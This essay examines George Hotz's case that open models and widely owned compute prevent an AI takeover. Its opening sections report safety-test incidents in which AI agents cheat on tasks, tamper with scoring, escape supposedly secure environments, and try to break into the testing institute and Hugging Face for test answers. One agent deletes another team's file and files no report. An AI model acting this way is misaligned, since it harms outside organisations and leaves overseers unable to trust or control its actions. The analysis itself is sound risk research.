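All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

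In one run, the researchers set up the exercise wrongly, so it had no solution. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had attacked "real people and organizations" in other tests at the institute. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) also described unauthorised actions online.

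Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic also got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Hiscott and colleagues add that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack.

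The Hugging Face break-in refutes the claim that a machine does harm only on request. A human had set the test, but no human had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Hotz could reply that people had told these agents to hack something, and that they merely hacked the wrong thing. That is true, but it doesn't rescue the claim, because nobody had requested the harm they did. The institute's misconfigured exercise is a milder case of the same kind. In both cases the model overreached on a task that a human had set, so neither was a rebellion.

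The hacking exercises might also exaggerate the problem, since they reward the skills that a model needs to break out. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

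Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The deleted file is also an example of overreach, though on a much more mundane task and without hacking. The lowest cheating rates partly support Hotz's argument that time helps, because they suggest that developers can train much of this behaviour away. AISI also attributes the differences between models largely to training. But it warns that the damage could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, since a more capable model can find ways to cheat that are harder to detect.

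Reinforcement learning, which Hotz correctly said language models were missing, also contributes to the problem, because cheating is sometimes the easiest way to get a high score. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) extends the same concern to higher-stakes settings. The link is plausible, but a 62.8% rate on office chores doesn't show how likely a model is to seize power.

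These cases also weaken Hotz's remark that AI isn't very different in kind from earlier technology. Unlike a steam engine, an agent chooses its own means of reaching a goal, and people find out afterwards what it chose.

None of these incidents refutes Hotz's denial of outright rebellion. That would take a model working against its makers for a purpose of its own that outlasted the task, such as resisting shutdown when no assignment gave it a reason to. But machines that hate their creators belong mostly to films, and the paperclip thought experiment doesn't involve one. Its AI does what somebody asked, with far too much power and no limit on how far it goes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face for the answers to a test were a small, clumsy version of this.

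## His case that open models and widely owned compute prevent a takeover

Hotz expects people rather than machines to do the harm, and to prevent it, he wants to give everybody an AI that runs on hardware they own. In episode #387, he told Fridman that publishing models was the only way to avoid a paperclip catastrophe. He founded tiny corp to work on the hardware.

### The argument

Hotz made his case in pieces over more than an hour of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He started from the claim that intelligence is dangerous in both humans and machines. He said he is more afraid of meeting a human in the woods who looks as if he has been there a while than of meeting a bear (01:36:32). AI adds to the intelligence of whoever uses it, and Hotz thinks plenty of people would like to use it on others.

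Hotz argued that the danger of intelligence depends on who has it. He had once shown his viewers a picture of a man in a factory farm full of chickens (02:50:19). When some viewers suggested that the man dominates the chickens because he is bigger, Hotz gave the example of a cattle farm, where the animals are bigger than the man. He said that if one organisation has all the intelligence, everyone else will be the chickens, but that "there's no chicken man" if everybody has it.

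He makes a similar argument about the paperclip maximiser. In his view, safety advocates who want a single model under their control will build the thing they fear, and nobody can be turned into paperclips "if everybody has an AI" (01:31:33). He didn't explain why, but presumably he meant that the other AIs would obstruct the maximiser.

Hotz said a personal AI would protect its owner from manipulation. If an intelligence agency sent a thousand bots to persuade him of something, an AI on his own computer could spot them and block them like ads (01:42:44). Fridman had pointed out that a small trusted group controls America's nuclear weapons. Hotz answered that nuclear weapons can't defend against other nuclear weapons. He also thinks that good people outnumber bad ones, and that anyone who believes in democracy must think so too. He therefore expects most owners to be good if everybody gets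 AI, whereas a small group of owners might turn out to be bad.

Hotz said he would respect the view that nobody should have AI, just as he would respect the view that nobody should have guns (01:40:55), but not the view that only "trusted authorities" should have AI. He worried less about whether AI companies could align their machines than about whether the companies were aligned with him.

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 angered Hotz because he thought the company was using safety as an excuse, but he was happy for a company to keep its weights closed if its reason was that they are its product (01:39:03). This is odd, because if open models are the only protection against a takeover, withholding them weakens that protection whatever the company's motive.

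### A good majority and a single attack

Having more good people than bad doesn't prevent a disaster that a single attack can cause. Suppose a million people have a powerful model, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The good people can lower that figure only by stopping attacks. If they stopped 99 in every 100, it would fall to about 1%, but it would return to 63% if a hundred million people had the model, even with the same share stopped.

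Hotz had made a similar point. In the opening minutes of the 2020 Lex Fridman Podcast captions, a speaker who is almost certainly Hotz says that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by a point every year, and that "Technology democratizes the destruction of the world." This is a variation on an old joke of Yudkowsky's, in which it drops by a point every 18 months. On the usual IQ scale, about 250,000 people alive today would score at least 160 and about 11 million at least 145. If the threshold started at 160 and fell by a point a year, the number of people who met it would grow more than 40-fold in 15 years.

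When Fridman raised bomb-making in 2023, Hotz said that anyone foolish enough to ask a chatbot how to blow up a local building could never get the materials, and that a serious bomber would find the information anyway. That was a fair answer about the chatbots of 2023, which mostly repeated what was already online. It gets weaker as models supply skill as well as information, and Hotz himself looked forward to more capable models, including AI friends more intelligent than he is.

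His experience also complicates the claim that good people outnumber bad people. He judged 95% of the people he met as a hacker to be good and 5% to be bad, and found the reverse when he went into business (01:50:06). He acknowledged that this might be his bias, but if he is right, giving everyone the same model would still leave bad people with most of the money and chips to run it.

### Attack and defence

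Whether the good majority can stop attacks depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. In 2020 Hotz said that the defence wins in cryptography but that the attacker has the advantage with nuclear weapons, because it is much easier to build a warhead that splits into a hundred smaller ones than to shoot down all hundred.

In 2023 Hotz treated AI as more like cryptography. But his examples were ads, spam and bots, which reach people through a screen that a friendly AI can read first, and an ad that gets through does little harm. Against an engineered virus, which doesn't arrive through a screen, people would need vaccines, masks and clean air, and somebody has to manufacture and deliver those however good the software is. Even cryptography looks a little less secure than it did. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed weaknesses that their models had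 found. They said these posed no immediate threat to the public, and they restricted access to the findings.

Hacking falls somewhere between spam and viruses. Some evidence on it comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which includes an October 2026 test of the open model GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish their code, so anyone can read a fix and work out what was wrong before the update reaches users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. The developers can respond by shipping updates faster, but until they do, an attacker with an open model has the advantage.

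Open models have helped defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

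Attacks by people using AI rose sharply in autumn 2026. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Investigators think many involved AI. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

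This partly supports Hotz's argument. Defences worked for the people who used them, and the attackers could still have used the resold models if the open ones had been closed. But the victims had access to the same precautions and hadn't taken them. An ad blocker protects only the people who install it, and Hotz's argument holds only if the good majority defend themselves as diligently as a small minority attacks. A disaster on the scale of a pandemic would also reach people who had taken every precaution.

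### Whether the AIs would side with their owners

Hotz's argument also assumes that each AI will serve its owner. He seems to have noticed this, because he told Fridman that it would be "more important than ever" for the AI in a headset to be aligned with the wearer (02:48:42). If the AIs have their own aims, giving one to everybody could leave people facing many AIs instead of one, and the AIs might prefer to bargain with each other.

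Yudkowsky pressed this objection in their debate in August 2023. He argued that sufficiently intelligent AIs would divide up the gains rather than waste resources on fighting, and would have no reason to give people a share. Hotz expected the AIs to fight. Their argument centered on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two AIs can together seize something worth 10. If both keep a bargain to split it, they get 5 each. If only one cheats, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, they fight over it and get 1 each. Each AI does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 instead of 5.

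Yudkowsky answered that programs can show each other their source code, so an AI could check that the other will keep its promise before making its own. Hotz wasn't convinced, and the check is difficult because an AI that receives source code can't easily tell whether the other machine is running it.

Hotz's larger argument can fail even if he is right about source code. Countries and cartels often keep bargains without knowing each other's intentions, because they expect to deal with each other again. If the two AIs play repeatedly, and one act of cheating leads to fighting in every later round, each does at least as well by keeping the bargain as by cheating whenever the chance of another round is at least three in seven, or about 43%.

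Fighting among the AIs would not necessarily help people either, just as rivalry among thousands of farmers has done very little for their chickens.

In another debate that year, with Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open-source AI group EleutherAI, Hotz argued that spreading AI widely would stop any one system from dominating. He also expected AI capabilities to keep growing exponentially. If they do, people will contribute less and less to what they and their AIs can do together, and the balance of power will increasingly be between the AIs. That balance protects people only as long as the AIs do what their owners want.

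Hotz has also worried about a monoculture since 2020. If most people run copies of the two or three best open models, "everybody has an AI" means that everybody has nearly the same one, with the same flaws. An attack that works against one copy may work against them all.

### How far behind the open models are

In 2023 Hotz's hero was Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had released the weights of its LLaMA model. Hotz said he had lost $80,000 investing in Meta the year before and that LLaMA had made the loss worthwhile. Meta's approach has since changed. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an interface that Meta controls.

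Other companies have taken Meta's place. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days earlier a public closed model had first reached an open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap was already a few months in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days behind.

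Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months and AISI at four to seven, down from the six to ten months AISI measured for earlier open models. All these figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

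The current situation is about as good as Hotz could have hoped for. No one controls all the intelligence, and anyone with enough hardware can run a model that would have led the world a few months ago. But how much a three-month lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. If AI doubles in power every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If AI research speeds up until the doubling takes a week, the same lead amounts to 13 doublings, or a factor of about 8,000. Hotz's confidence in open models therefore depends on his doubts about a fast takeoff. It also depends on a handful of companies continuing to give away models that cost a great deal to train, and Meta has already changed its mind about doing so.

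### The price of a person

Hotz thought hardware mattered just as much. He said he had started to worry about what would happen if Nvidia became a monopoly, and how long it would then be before a government nationalised it (00:40:25). He also didn't want to rely on rented computers, because somebody else could switch them off.

He blamed software for Nvidia's dominance. Several start-ups had built good AI chips, but hardly anyone used them because making a new chip work with PyTorch, the standard library, meant writing and tuning about 250 routines. Tinygrad reduces all of a neural network's calculations to about 25 basic operations, so a new chip has far less to support. Tiny corp would use it to sell the tinybox, a quiet computer that plugs into an ordinary wall socket. Hotz called the company's work "the great struggle of the next six years" and said that the less centralised computing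 was, the better everyone's chances would be (02:49:54).

The tinybox did come out. tiny corp's *tinybox* describes a red version with six AMD graphics cards, a green one with six from Nvidia, and a newer green one with four. The first two have 144 gigabytes of graphics memory each. That was enough for the largest open model Hotz knew of in 2023, which took up 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.5 terabytes. Holding it would require 11 tinyboxes, which would cost $165,000 at the $15,000 each that Hotz promised. People at home can't run the best open model, but they can still run smaller ones, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a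 year.

Hotz's unit of 20 petaflops per person shows how unevenly people own computing power. A tinybox is equivalent to about a twentieth of a person. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have as much computing power as about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly a petaflop per H100, that is equivalent to about 85,000 people. A single one-gigawatt data centre, the size that the largest AI companies were building in 2026, could run about 700,000 H100s if each took 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. That is equivalent to 35,000 people, and newer chips would raise the number.

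Ownership has also become more concentrated since Hotz's 2023 interview. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The figures leave out some owners, and use is less concentrated than ownership because these companies rent out many of their chips. However, the owners can still cut off their customers' access.

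Tiny corp has responded with a bigger machine, the exabox, which costs $10 million and comes in a shipping container. It is taking orders now, with the first deliveries due in mid-2027. daily.dev reports that the exabox could do a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations in ten weeks at half its top speed. This implies a top speed of about an exaflop, equal to the compute of 50 people at $200,000 per person. The same compute cost about $300,000 per person in tinyboxes, so the price has fallen by a third. If prices had halved every 18 months since 2023, it would be about $47,000 by mid-2027.

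The exabox would let a university or a medium-sized company train a serious model, which helps Hotz's case, but it wouldn't let them keep up with the leading developers. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations. One exabox would need about 32 years to do that many.

In the chicken argument, open weights give everybody the same model, but OpenAI can run about 1.7 million times as much computation as the owner of one tinybox. Hotz himself said that a feed backed by a hundred humanities' worth of intelligence would be impossible to resist. A filter running on a tinybox, with a twentieth of a person's computing power, seems a weak defence against that unless manipulation is vastly easier to spot than to produce.

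### Anarchy and tyranny

Hotz's better argument doesn't require the good people to win. He told Fridman that he didn't like anarchy but would always take it over tyranny, explaining, "Anarchy you have a chance" (01:38:12). He accused Yudkowsky and other rationalists of misunderstanding political power, which he said never ends up with the people you want to have it.

Small yearly risks add up, which supports his case. If a body that controls all advanced AI has a 1% chance each year of falling into the wrong hands, the chance of that happening within a century is about 63%. Whoever took control would also be hard to remove. Past tyrants needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to obey, and a tyrant with enough AI would need far fewer of them.

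But anarchy gives people a chance only if they survive it. Hotz thinks killing the whole species is incredibly hard, so he can treat a disaster as something to rebuild from. Yudkowsky thinks one mistake could kill everybody, and if so, it makes sense to risk a tyranny that somebody might one day overthrow. Their disagreement about open models comes largely from this disagreement about extinction, which counting good and bad people won't settle.

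Hotz also leaves out arrangements between his two futures. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which was much better at hacking than earlier models, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This is close to the access for trusted authorities that Hotz rejects, and he could fairly ask who chose them. But open models are about six months behind in hacking, so the arrangement gives defenders only a temporary head start to fix their software, which requires much less trust than permanent control.
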